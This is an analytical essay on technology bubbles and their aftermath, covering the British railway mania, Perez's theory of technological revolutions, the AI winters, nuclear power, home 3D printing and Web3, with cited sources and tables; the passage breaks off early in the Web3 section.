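Promoters told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines tended to cost 50% to 100% more, and most seem to have brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Yearly income, before fuel, staff and repairs, was therefore between 2.5% and 5% of the construction cost instead of the 10% investors expected. If those expenses took 37% of income, the share assumed in the plans for the lines that became the East Anglian Railway, the promised return was 6.3% and the actual return was between 1.6% and 3.1%.

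Odlyzko estimates that investors lost about a third of what they invested, though some did much worse than others. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York & North Midland rose from £50 to £120, then fell to £20 by 1849. Charles Darwin's main railway holding was down only about 55% from its peak. People at the time often blamed fraud, particularly by George Hudson, the "Railway King". Odlyzko thinks fraud hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them, since profits also plunged at well-run companies that had joined in the expansion.

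He also argues that investors had the figures to foresee this. The whole industry earned £6.21 million in the year to June 1845, and investors were implicitly counting on £30 million to £50 million by 1850, in an economy of about £500 million. The table's figure for 1850 is under £14 million. Some economic historians reject collective delusion as an explanation and think that dividends, growth and risk explain share prices throughout the period. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner) uses investor records and finds very few naive investors. It also finds that railway insiders did no better than other experienced people. These findings are at least partly compatible with Odlyzko's argument, because experienced investors can share a bad forecast of demand.

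The investors' confidence came partly from an earlier bust, which is a problem for anyone who uses past busts to make predictions. Britain had had another railway mania in the mid-1830s, about half the size. The speculation collapsed, but the lines opened and investors made money. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes it as a rare case of a wildly speculative mania that paid off. By the 1840s, people thought the earlier boom had collapsed too soon. Investors in 1845 therefore had a recent example, from the same industry and country, of a technology that had recovered from a crash. Odlyzko traces the delusions behind their losses to that experience.

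### Did Britain build too much?

By 1914 Britain had about 20,000 miles of railway. The economist Mark Casson, in *The World's First Railway System* (2009), designed an alternative network of 13,000 miles that he argued would have served the country equally well. It would have cost about 25% less to build, a saving of around 15% of a year's GDP according to *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016). Experts in the 1850s made similar estimates of the waste. Samuel Laing, a railway chairman, put it at about 25% of the cost, and the engineer Robert Stephenson first estimated 14% to 18%, then raised his estimate to about 25%. They were judging a network of only 7,000 miles, so the close match with Casson may be partly luck.

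Casson and Odlyzko disagree about whether planners would have done better. Casson blames the government for giving up the planning role that the Board of Trade's railway department had in 1844 and 1845. Odlyzko thinks planners would have wrongly assumed, as everyone else did, that most passengers would travel between big cities. This belief made "direct lines" fashionable, which ran as straight as possible and bypassed the towns along the way. The Manchester and Leeds Railway planned for an average trip of 31 miles, but its passengers averaged 14. In 1852 the engineer John Hawkshaw said the government would have laid down "rigid unbending straight lines" and left many towns without a service.

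Odlyzko has the stronger argument, but it isn't conclusive. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister at the height of the mania, ardently supported direct lines, and the railway department had recommended a prominent one. But in late 1845 *The Times* was attacking the department for favouring branches over direct lines, so the department might have resisted the fashion. Either way, the mania was an expensive way to fund a railway network, even though much of what it left behind was useful, as with telecom ducts.

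### Perez's theory

Perez presented her theory in a 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. In her account, a revolution begins when an older set of technologies runs out of ways to grow, and financiers look for somewhere else to put their money. For the next 20 to 30 years, which she calls the installation period, they pay for experiments with the new technology. The successes attract more money than the available projects can use. Investors stop caring about dividends and buy shares to resell them, which produces a bubble. Perez accepts the case for productive bubbles, in which speculators pay for infrastructure long before it earns a profit. She adds that a new network works properly only when it covers most of a country, so its builders need a lot of money at the start.

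The crash leads to a "turning point", a period of recession in which governments regulate finance and reform institutions. If they do this well, a deployment period, or golden age, of two or three decades follows. Companies that invest in production take over from financiers and spread the technology through the rest of the economy. Perez gives the following list in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (2009). The last column is simple subtraction.

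| Start | Revolution | Bubble | Collapse | Deployment | Years from start to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Mechanisation and water transport | Canal mania | 1793 | Great British Leap | 22 |
| 1829 | Steam and iron railways | Railway mania | 1847 | Victorian Boom | 18 |
| 1875 | Steel and heavy engineering | Several, in railways, ports, ships and telegraphs around the world | 1890–93 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the US | 15–18 |
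| 1908 | Cars, oil and petrochemicals | Roaring Twenties | 1929 | Post-war boom | 21 |
| 1971 | Information and digital communications | Internet mania, then the financial boom of the 2000s | 2000 and 2007–08 | Global "Knowledge Society" boom, with a question mark | 29, or 36–37 |

Railways fit Perez's theory well. She cites estimates that they accounted for nearly 55% of Britain's fixed investment in 1847, and she dates the Victorian Boom from 1850. But in her theory the economy has the golden age, and the shares or even the technology at the centre of the bubble may not recover. The first bubble on her list was in canals, which railways later made redundant. People who cite Perez to predict that a particular technology will recover are claiming more than she does.

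### The theory as a forecast

Perez knew how her cases had ended when she chose them. In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2017), she traces them to the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev, who identified "long waves" of growth in the 1920s, and to Joseph Schumpeter, who worked out in 1939 which technologies belonged to each wave. She later dropped the growth figures and dated each surge by the spread of its technologies. But because the list was originally based on swings in growth, it was likely to contain some prosperous periods.

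Perez added finance to her theory last. *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025) quotes her as saying that she discovered its crucial role during the Nasdaq boom of the late 1990s. By the time her book came out, the first four surges were over and the internet bubble had burst, so only later events can test the theory against outcomes she did not already know.

Those events have not fit the theory well. In March 2002 the economist W. Brian Arthur used it to argue that the golden age of the information revolution was still to come, according to *In the press*, a page on Perez's website. After the second crash, in 2008, Perez decided that the two busts were stages of one event, equivalent to 1929. *Articles and Blogs* lists her June 2022 article on why the installation period had lasted so long. In 2024 she thought the world was on the threshold of a golden age. She allows for a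 turning point of "two to thirteen years or more", but 26 years have now passed since the Nasdaq peaked and 18 since the crash of 2008. The delay doesn't contradict her range, because "or more" sets no upper limit, but that also makes the range useless as a deadline.

The earlier gaps also vary. The Victorian Boom began three years after the collapse of 1847. The post-war boom began 16 or 21 years after 1929, since Perez has dated it from both 1945 and 1950. In the 2025 interview she starts the Belle Époque in 1871, four years before the steel revolution and about twenty years before the crash that should have preceded it. She may have been using the usual dates for that period of French history, but forecasting requires more consistent dates.

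Deployment is also less orderly than the theory suggests. Perez describes it as a time of more organic growth, when production rather than finance directs investment. But in the middle of the Victorian Boom, Britain had another railway mania, which added about as much track as the one in the 1840s. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) compares its financial innovations to those of the 2008 crisis. Perez's table includes only one of Britain's railway bubbles, of which there were at least three, and an observer in 1837 or 1866 would have had trouble telling which was the turning point.

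Researchers can make almost any detailed pattern fit so few cases. Bertrand Roehner (2003), who greatly enjoyed the book, warned in a review for economic historians that it is risky to draw firm conclusions from a theory with more adjustable parts than observations. He suggested adding many smaller revolutions, such as those that nylon, plastics and jet airliners brought to their industries. This would help, provided that researchers also added failed technologies.

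Perez defines a technological revolution as a cluster of innovations capable of transforming the whole economy and driving decades of development. A technology that boomed, crashed and faded away would not qualify, so it could never count against her theory. Because her list is selected on the outcome, it can't give the odds of recovery. Lü Peng, in a May 2026 article about robots quoted on Perez's website, takes the theory to imply that a burst bubble is an endpoint if the technology never becomes good enough. That is sensible, but it requires knowing during the crash whether the technology will become good enough, which is what people wanted the theory to help with.

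### The replies

Perez denies being a technological determinist, and in 2009 she warned against interpreting the sequence mechanically. In a passage that Stratechery quotes, she says only that a golden age "can follow", depending on institutional and social choices. She argues that the golden age was delayed after 2000 because the losses fell mainly on the Nasdaq, the recession was short, and cheap money and new markets in China revived speculation before the public demanded strict controls on finance. Just Two Things' *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022) lists further reasons from her June 2022 article, including that this revolution is global and that it replaces mental work instead of manual work.

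This is a fair answer to the charge that she promised a golden age. It also makes the forecast much weaker, because a golden age now follows a crash only if governments act well. Testing the forecast therefore requires a way to judge governments before the golden age arrives or fails to, and Perez offers a partial one. She says that before each earlier golden age, the leading states gave the economy a clear direction, restrained monopolies and finance, and spent more on the common good. Someone could test the forecast by scoring today's governments on these three things and publishing the scores in advance.

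Others defend the theory by arguing that deployment has already happened. Just Two Things argues that the digital surge has followed the model closely and is near its end, but that Perez is wrong to expect deployment to be a golden age. The deployment period from 1893 to 1908 was a time of extreme inequality and violent industrial unrest. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) similarly argues that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook grew by reinvesting their own profits, as the theory predicts for companies during deployment. This defense keeps the theory's dates but drops the golden age, which is the part optimists care about. It also means that people who know the theory well have placed much the same years both before deployment and near its end. Roehner thought in January 2003 that deployment had already begun.

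### Where AI would fit

In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), Perez calls AI a revolutionary technology within the information revolution rather than a new technological revolution. She compares it to plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production and spread into every industry. She still seems to expect a crash. In August 2025 she said that crashes had marked all cycles of innovation and that today was "no different". In the interview published that October, she said a financial crisis was in the making, citing world debt of almost four times global GDP rather than AI shares. The headline of an Irish Times column about her work, *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), is a bolder forecast than she usually makes.

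Others think AI could be the start of a sixth revolution, and Battelle Media's *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?* (2025) says much depends on whether it is. If a new revolution began with ChatGPT in 2022, the past gaps of 15 to 29 years would put its great crash between 2037 and 2051. The fall in AI shares in late 2026 would then be one of the smaller early busts that Perez also describes, with a much worse one to come. If AI belongs to the information revolution instead, that revolution has already had its double bubble, and her table has no place for a third. Plastics, her own comparison, have no bubble in the table. Her followers could fit an AI crash into either version, and a boom without a crash into the second, so an owner of AI shares can't use the theory to decide whether to hold or sell.

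## Artificial intelligence's own busts in the 1970s and late 1980s

AI has been through two downturns, known as "AI winters", which began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Optimists point out that AI recovered both times, and sceptics that it has disappointed people before. Governments paid for much of the early work, so both busts were largely falls in research funding, though the second also included a commercial collapse. Today's AI also works very differently from the AI of the 1980s, so it is not obvious that the same technology crashed and recovered.

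### The promises of the 1960s and the Lighthill report

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to do any job in an organisation. Simon and most other leading researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules of logic. These programs could solve small puzzles but not larger problems, because the number of possibilities grew too fast. If a program has ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 100 billion billion possible 20-step plans.

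Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its funding, after a scientific panel reported in 1966 that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American agencies had spent about $20 million on it by then.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. It published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill saw some respectable achievements in automating particular tasks and in modelling the brain, but he was much harsher about the attempt to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. He wrote that no part of AI had "produced the major impact that was then promised".

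The survey was less independent than it looked. In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him beforehand. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), saying that the council wanted a reason to stop funding one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh.

British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next big programme was Alvey, which began in 1983 with £350 million for computing research, including AI. Accounts of the cuts seldom give a figure for the money AI lost. Lighthill, who was not a neutral witness, claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by forcing a reorganisation.

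The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), had given a few laboratories generous funding with few conditions. Congress then barred the agency from paying for research without a direct military use. Haigh dates this law to 1973, while others date it to 1969. In 1974 the agency cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract for speech research at Carnegie Mellon University. Congress was worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, so these cuts did not simply reflect a judgment about AI.

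Haigh doubts that there was a general collapse in the 1970s. The main professional group for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, and mentions of AI in books rose throughout the decade. Joining a society costs little, so membership is a weak measure of funding, but its near tripling is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. The cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose researchers later wrote many of the field's memoirs. If Haigh is right, AI has recovered from one general bust rather than two.

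The two downturns may have been connected. According to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), the computer scientist James Hendler lists the American funding cuts of the 1970s among the causes of the 1980s downturn.

### The boom in expert systems

The second boom was in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hand-written rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran them on test cases and corrected the ones that gave wrong results. In a system that checked computer orders, for example, one rule might require a second cabinet for any order with more than two disk drives. Developers could also sell the program's reasoning component as an empty "shell" for customers to fill with their own rules.

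The best-known success was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into working configurations. It started with 480 rules. Haigh reports that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system (*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Communications of the ACM, 2024). Another common figure is $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year.

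The difference matters because the rules needed constant maintenance. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. Assuming each cost the company $100,000 a year, the total was $5.9 million. That is small beside savings of $40 million a year, but it would cancel most of the savings in the other account. Few companies could afford such a team, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

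By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year in AI, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). Governments also invested, mostly out of fear of Japan, which had started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason logically and converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. DARPA responded in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which put about $1 billion into computing over ten years.

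In 1984 the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case to an AI conference. He imagined that within five years DARPA's self-driving vehicles and Japan's project would fail, every start-up would close, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid mentioning AI. He considered this unlikely, but much of it happened. DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987, and researchers did avoid the term "AI". Japan's project lasted until 1992, cost over ¥50 billion (about $400 million) and missed its main goals.

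### The collapse around 1987

The market for Lisp machines failed first. These were expensive workstations, made by companies such as Symbolics and Texas Instruments, with processors designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI. By 1987 ordinary workstations from Sun and others could run Lisp about as well for much less money, and sales of the specialised machines collapsed.

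The Lisp machine industry, often said to have been worth half a billion dollars when it disappeared in a single year, probably had lower annual sales than that. Manufacturers had sold only about 7,000 machines by 1988, which at $70,000 each, a plausible price for the time, would have brought in $490 million in total. Lisp machines lost their business to something better, as the canals had, because customers could move to a cheaper computer and keep running the same programs. The collapse was therefore poor evidence about demand for AI.

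The software companies declined more slowly. Senator follows four leading ones, all of which outlived the bust by years. Other firms bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999, Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and Intellicorp sold its assets in 2019. Their expert-system shells had been a weak product from the start. Collecting knowledge accounted for most of the cost of an expert system, and the shells came without any, so customers had to do that work themselves. The finished systems could not learn and gave unreliable answers to questions their rules did not cover.

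This failure was hard to foresee from how the industry began. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both grew out of impressive laboratory prototypes, won their inventors Turing awards (computing's highest prize), and were sold by start-ups with university connections. The database companies thrived, and one became Oracle.

The evidence for a general collapse is better for the late 1980s downturn than for the 1970s one. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered only in the early 2010s. By Senator's counts, the number of working systems presented at an annual conference on AI applications fell from 30 in 1989 to 16 in 1993, though the organisers' standards could have affected the numbers.

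Reliable figures for total sales or funding are scarce. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a Wall Street Journal headline from July 1990 about "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry, which suggests that sales were still rising three years after the Lisp machine market collapsed. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Universities kept teaching the subject, and in 1991 the main American guidelines for computer science degrees listed AI among the ten areas every student should cover.

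### The semantic web, a wave without a crash

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, argue that the years from 1995 to 2010, which most histories treat as a continuation of the winter, included a separate wave of AI. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and two colleagues proposed a "semantic web", in which pages would carry labels that computers could interpret. Programs called software agents would read the labels, reason about them and do errands such as scheduling meetings or buying things.

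Researchers had been excited about agents for some time. A 1996 survey warned that any information-based company that didn't invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, its author admitted that expectations had been too high. The table gives Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's counts of Google Scholar results for the exact phrase "software agents".

| Period | Results |
|---|---|
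| 1990–1994 | 463 |
| 1995–1999 | 6,320 |
| 2000–2004 | 15,700 |
| 2005–2009 | 16,700 |
| 2010–2014 | 16,300 |
| 2015–2019 | 15,400 |
| 2020–2024 | 13,700 |

Research on agents clearly boomed, but the count fell by only 18% from its peak to its latest level, which is hardly a bust. Agents' share of all research probably fell more, because the total kept growing. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also give 3.4 million search results for the semantic web, but that figure deserves little weight. The same kind of search returns 5.9 million results for software agents, about 70 times as many as a search for the exact phrase, so most of those pages probably just contain the two words separately.

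The grand plan failed. The logical languages were complicated and worked poorly with ordinary databases, and agents could not understand plain text. Some of the ideas survived in knowledge graphs, the networks of linked facts behind features like the information boxes in Google's search results. Historians may have overlooked the wave partly because its researchers avoided the term "AI", which had a bad reputation by then.

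The semantic web was a large programme that did not deliver what its founders had promised. It is a useful addition to the list of past booms because people had forgotten it, so a history of AI based on the famous episodes would have left it out. It is a less useful example of a bust, since Pitkäranta and Hyvönen measure publications rather than money.

### What brought AI back

Neural networks were the main reason for AI's return. A neural network is a program that learns from examples, by adjusting many numbers called weights, instead of following hand-written rules. The idea was older than expert systems. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a machine with 512 weights that learned to recognise simple images. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that there were many patterns a network with a single layer of weights could not recognise, and most AI researchers abandoned neural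 networks. Elaine Rich dismissed the approach in two sentences of her 1983 AI textbook.

Networks with more layers could overcome this limit, but researchers needed a way to train them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a method called backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to adjust the weights in every layer. The method needed large amounts of data and computing power. The web later supplied the data, and graphics chips made the computing affordable. In 2012 Hinton and two students used both to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which set off a rush of investment.

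Statistical methods had already replaced hand-written rules in work on language. From the 1970s a group at IBM trained a speech recogniser to predict the next word, though IBM did not call this work AI. The group used huge amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from the company's antitrust cases.

Haigh thinks the winter made room for new ideas because researchers lost faith in the old methods. This argument has some merit, but it does not show that the bust caused the recovery. IBM's speech research and the 1986 paper on backpropagation both came before the collapse. Researchers also developed neural networks largely outside the main AI departments, so it is unclear how much that work benefited from those departments' troubles.

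These other methods eventually achieved many of the goals on which earlier work had disappointed people. Lighthill wrote in 1972 that machine recognition of handwriting seemed "completely out of reach", and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". By 1996 neural networks were reading handwritten amounts on cheques, and by the end of the 1990s people could dictate to a home computer. Lighthill was largely right about the methods he had examined, but he could infer little from them about whether anyone would ever reach the goals.

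### Did the same technology return?

Whether AI is an example of recovery depends on what one counts as the technology.

| Unit | What happened after its downturn | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a field | Conference attendance took about 25 years to recover; use is now far greater than in the 1980s | Yes |
| Expert systems | The leading companies disappeared; rules became a feature of databases and business software | In part |
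| Lisp machines | Ordinary workstations replaced them | No |
| Neural networks | Researchers dropped them around 1969; they became dominant after 2012 | Yes |
| Machine translation | American funding dried up in 1966; it is now routine, by different methods | The goal did, but the method didn't |

Treated as a single technology, AI recovered twice, or once if Haigh is right about the 1970s, which suggests that it is worth waiting after a crash. Expert systems, considered separately, show that a useful technology can lose its industry and survive as a minor part of other products. Companies still automate decisions with hand-written rules, but since the 1990s they have usually called this "business logic". Customers might consider that a success, but investors in an expert-system company such as Teknowledge would not.

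Neural networks are the best example for optimists, because the same basic idea came back. But it took more than 40 years to become dominant, and Rosenblatt, who died in 1971, didn't live to see it. Adding up the table's rows wouldn't give a base rate, because the rows overlap. Neural networks are part of AI, and their success is the main reason the first row has a "yes".

The broadest unit also depends on a choice of name. During the 2010s, most people who worked on neural networks called their subject machine learning or deep learning. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh observes that the computer industry usually invents new names for old ideas, but in this case it gave new technology an old name. He thinks companies did so because films and novels had made "artificial intelligence" familiar. If they had kept the term "machine learning", people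 might now remember AI as a 1980s fashion that faded and machine learning as a technology that succeeded without a bust, even though the machines and their users would be the same.

The two eras had people in common as well as a name. Hinton, for example, studied AI at Edinburgh, the main target of Lighthill's report. A field can endure by keeping its people, problems and university posts even as its methods change. That would have been some reassurance to a student choosing a career in 1988, but not to a Symbolics shareholder.

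How broadly to define a technology therefore depends on the decision being made. An investor needs to know about a company or product, an engineer about a method, and a government about a whole field or goal. As with WAP and Pong machines, a broader definition makes the outcome look better, partly because it allows more ways to succeed. AI could recover after a future crash even if language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, did not.

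### The Economist's argument against the hype cycle

In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, The Economist used the AI winters as its first evidence against the hype cycle. It argued that versions of AI had swung between hype and despair for decades "without moving to the final stage", widespread adoption. It added that research interest in AI was still declining as late as 2020, and that only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services.

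The claim about adoption is out of date if it is applied to AI as a whole. Senator cites a survey in which 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function in 2024. That survey asked a much broader question than the one behind the 5.1% figure, so comparing the two can't show how fast use grew, but AI is now clearly in widespread use. The claim about research interest was doubtful even when The Economist made it. Haigh describes a frenzy of investment in machine learning in the 2010s that quickly outgrew the AI boom of the 1980s. A measure that showed falling interest in 2020 may have tracked the term "AI" rather than the research itself.

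People working in AI were not always better than outsiders at judging the field's prospects. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Ten Years after ImageNet* asked whether another AI winter was coming after nearly ten years of hype.

AI's success does not validate the hype cycle, though, because AI had at least two peaks rather than one and took about half a century to succeed, much longer than Gartner allowed even for slow technologies. Expert systems fit The Economist's argument better, since they declined and never regained their former importance. Reclassifying AI as a success would change only one entry in The Economist's count, so its six-in-ten estimate would barely move.

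## Busts with a partial recovery, none, or a disputed one

Railways, video games, the internet and AI all became far bigger after their crashes. Looking only at such cases would be selecting on the outcome, so this section covers technologies that turned out differently. American nuclear power stopped expanding after its bust but still supplies more than a sixth of the country's electricity. Most homes never got a 3D printer, and Web3 did not replace the ordinary web. Solar power is harder to classify because it had either no bust or a severe one, depending on the measure.

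### American nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, spoke of a day when electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* explains that this meant customers would pay a low fixed monthly fee and use as much as they liked.

The early market was partly artificial. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 review for the government's Energy Information Administration (EIA), says that Westinghouse and General Electric sold a number of plants at fixed prices and had to absorb large unexpected costs. Pessimists warn about this kind of selling below cost, but it worked as marketing. *Atomic Power Plants*, an article published in Resources at the time, reported that in 1966 utilities chose nuclear for more than half of the new steam-driven generating capacity they planned, and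 that the commission kept raising its forecasts.

By 1972 the commission expected the country to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the capacity of one large reactor.) The country actually had 98 gigawatts that year, 12% of the low forecast. The table uses figures from EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors | Output (billion kWh) | Share of US electricity |
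|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 15 | 8 | 0.6% |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 84 | 4.5% |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 | 173 | 9.0% |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 | 276 | 12.5% |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 | 283 | 12.6% |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 | 577 | 19.0% |
| 2000 | 0 | 0 | 104 | 754 | 19.8% |

Reactor orders fell from 42 in 1973 to 2 in 1978, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The accident, which people often blame for the bust, made it worse. Utilities eventually cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered, and 53 of those cancellations came before 1979. They never finished any of the 41 reactors they ordered from 1974 to 1978. By 1983 they had spent about $10 billion on projects they then scrapped, according to the trade magazine POWER.

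One cause was a slowdown in American electricity demand, which grew 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973 but only 2.9% a year over the next two decades. A planner in 1973 who expected the old rate to continue would have prepared for demand to almost quintuple in 20 years, but it rose by about 80%. Utilities therefore needed fewer new power plants of any kind, not just reactors.

The other cause was cost. CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, found that building 75 reactors cost an average of 207% more than first estimated, or about three times the estimate, before interest. Utilities learned from these overruns, but too slowly. For reactors started in 1976 and 1977, they estimated $1,630 per kilowatt in 2006 dollars, more than the $1,279 that reactors started ten years earlier had actually cost. The newer reactors ended up costing $4,377. The sample leaves out reactors that utilities finished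 after 1986 or abandoned, so it probably understates the problem.

Builders moved to much larger reactors before they had much experience with small ones, and they custom-built most of them. Construction took so long that the lessons of one reactor came too late for the next. After Three Mile Island, regulators required many design changes and extra checks, and the average plant's staff grew from 150 people in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990. Reactors had always been expensive to build but cheap to run. Gielecki and Hewlett found that by 1992 they cost about as much to run as fossil-fuel plants.

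Yet nuclear output increased ninefold between 1973 and 2000. Much of that came from reactors that utilities ordered before the bust and finished afterwards, just as British railway companies kept opening lines after their shares had crashed. Operators also got much better at running reactors. Between 1990 and 2000, the number of reactors fell from 112 to 104, but output rose 31% because the average reactor went from producing 66% of its maximum possible output to 88%. An observer in 1980 who looked only at use would have correctly predicted a long future for reactors but missed that the industry had stopped growing.

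Other countries' experience suggests that the technology did not make the American bust inevitable. France built most of its reactors in the 1970s and 1980s to a few standard designs and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. CBO also cites two Japanese reactors that a Tokyo utility built in the 1990s at close to the estimated cost. But overruns also happened outside the United States. By 2007, a reactor in Finland was already €700 million over its €3 billion estimate.

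### Two nuclear revivals

Nobody in the United States started building a nuclear reactor between 1977 and 2013, largely because gas looked cheaper for much of that time, according to *Nuclear Power in the USA* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group. Utilities became interested again in the 2000s, and by the end of 2011 they had applied for licences for 28 reactors, according to the EIA's *Nuclear Energy*. They have finished two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Falling gas prices helped to end the revival.

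A second revival is now under way, partly because data centres need so much power. Its most concrete results so far involve old reactors. *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) describes efforts to reopen three closed plants. The owner of one, Palisades in Michigan, had loaded the fuel by late November 2026 but had not restarted the reactor (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Separately, the Department of Energy has conditionally offered a $5 billion loan to raise output at 15 working reactors (Canary Media, *The DOE announces $5B loan to Constellation for nuclear uprates*).

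Plans for new reactors are much larger but less certain. The department has also conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans for the slow-to-make parts of up to ten large reactors, according to *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (World Nuclear News, 2026). *How Much More Financial Aid Will Nuclear Industry Get During Trump 2.0?* (Industrial Info Resources) counts about $247 billion of proposed projects that would start construction in 2027 or later. *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young, 2026) reports that a permit for the reactor developer X-energy has raised hopes of a comeback, but that costs are still high and some projects are in trouble.

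A count of proposals in 2011 would have overestimated the first revival by a factor of 14, so the $247 billion deserves considerable scepticism. According to Texas 2036's *Texas’ Reliable Nuclear Power Generation, 2000-2025*, nobody was building another American reactor close to the size of Vogtle's in mid-2026. EIA's *Nuclear explained* reports that the country has 94 working reactors and that nuclear power supplied 17% of its electricity in 2025. In the agency's baseline projection, capacity is almost unchanged in 2050 and nuclear's share falls to between 12% and 15%. That is far from a boom, though official nuclear forecasts have a poor record and this one could be too low.

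Nuclear power has therefore made a partial recovery at best. It has been one of the country's main sources of electricity for 40 years, but it never made electricity too cheap to meter, and reactor orders have not come close to their 1973 level in over half a century.

### 3D printing at home

A 3D printer builds an object by adding thin layers of plastic, metal or another material. Manufacturers have used the machines since the 1980s, mainly to make prototypes. After an important patent expired in 2009, small companies began selling printers that hobbyists could afford. Enthusiasts predicted that every home would have one and that people would print household goods instead of buying them. In 2013 President Obama said that 3D printing had "the potential to revolutionize the way we make almost everything".

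Shares in the two main listed 3D printer makers peaked in January 2014. Over the next two years, 3D Systems lost about 93% of its value and Stratasys nearly 90%. 3D Systems stopped making its home printer, the Cube, at the end of 2015. The figures in the table are approximate, and the industry totals are based on estimates by the consultancy Wohlers Associates.

| | Around the peak | Around the low | Later |
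|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Systems' share price | $96 (January 2014) | $7 (January 2016) | $2 (late 2025) |
| 3D Systems' revenue | $513 million (2013) | $666 million (2015) | $440 million (2024) |
| Industry revenue worldwide | $3 billion (2013) | $5 billion (2015) | $20 billion (2023) |
| Low-cost printers sold | 70,000 (2013) | 280,000 (2015) | Over 1 million (first quarter of 2025) |

Amazon in 2001 and 3D Systems in 2015 had each lost more than 90% of their share price while their sales rose. Amazon later became one of the biggest companies in the world, while 3D Systems shrank. Rising sales during a crash are therefore weaker evidence of a company's prospects than Amazon's case alone suggests. The rate of growth might have helped to tell the two apart, since Amazon's sales rose about 26% in 2002 and 3D Systems' sales rose only 2% in 2015.

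Industrial use of 3D printing kept growing. Manufacturers now print most custom hearing-aid shells, the moulds for clear dental braces and some parts of jet engines. Most of these products have to fit one person or are too intricate to make in other ways. Printing is a poor way to make a plastic cup, because a factory can make thousands of identical ones for a few cents each.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* counted home 3D printers among the technologies that had not returned, but sales of cheap printers make that debatable. Manufacturers shipped more than a million of them in the first three months of 2025, about 14 times as many as in all of 2013, according to the research firm CONTEXT. Most came from Chinese companies such as Creality and Bambu Lab, which made the printers cheaper and much easier to use.

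But The Economist is right about the original promise. Even if every cheap printer sold worldwide at that rate went to a different American household, reaching them all would take more than 30 years. Home 3D printing has become a successful hobby, but almost everyone who bought the shares in 2014 expected more.

### Web3

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, so no single company controls it. The backers of Web3 wanted to use blockchains to rebuild social networks, games and online marketplaces. Users would own tokens, tradable digital assets that might also give them votes on how a service was run. At the peak in 2021 and early 2022, investors talked about such services replacing companies like Facebook and Google.

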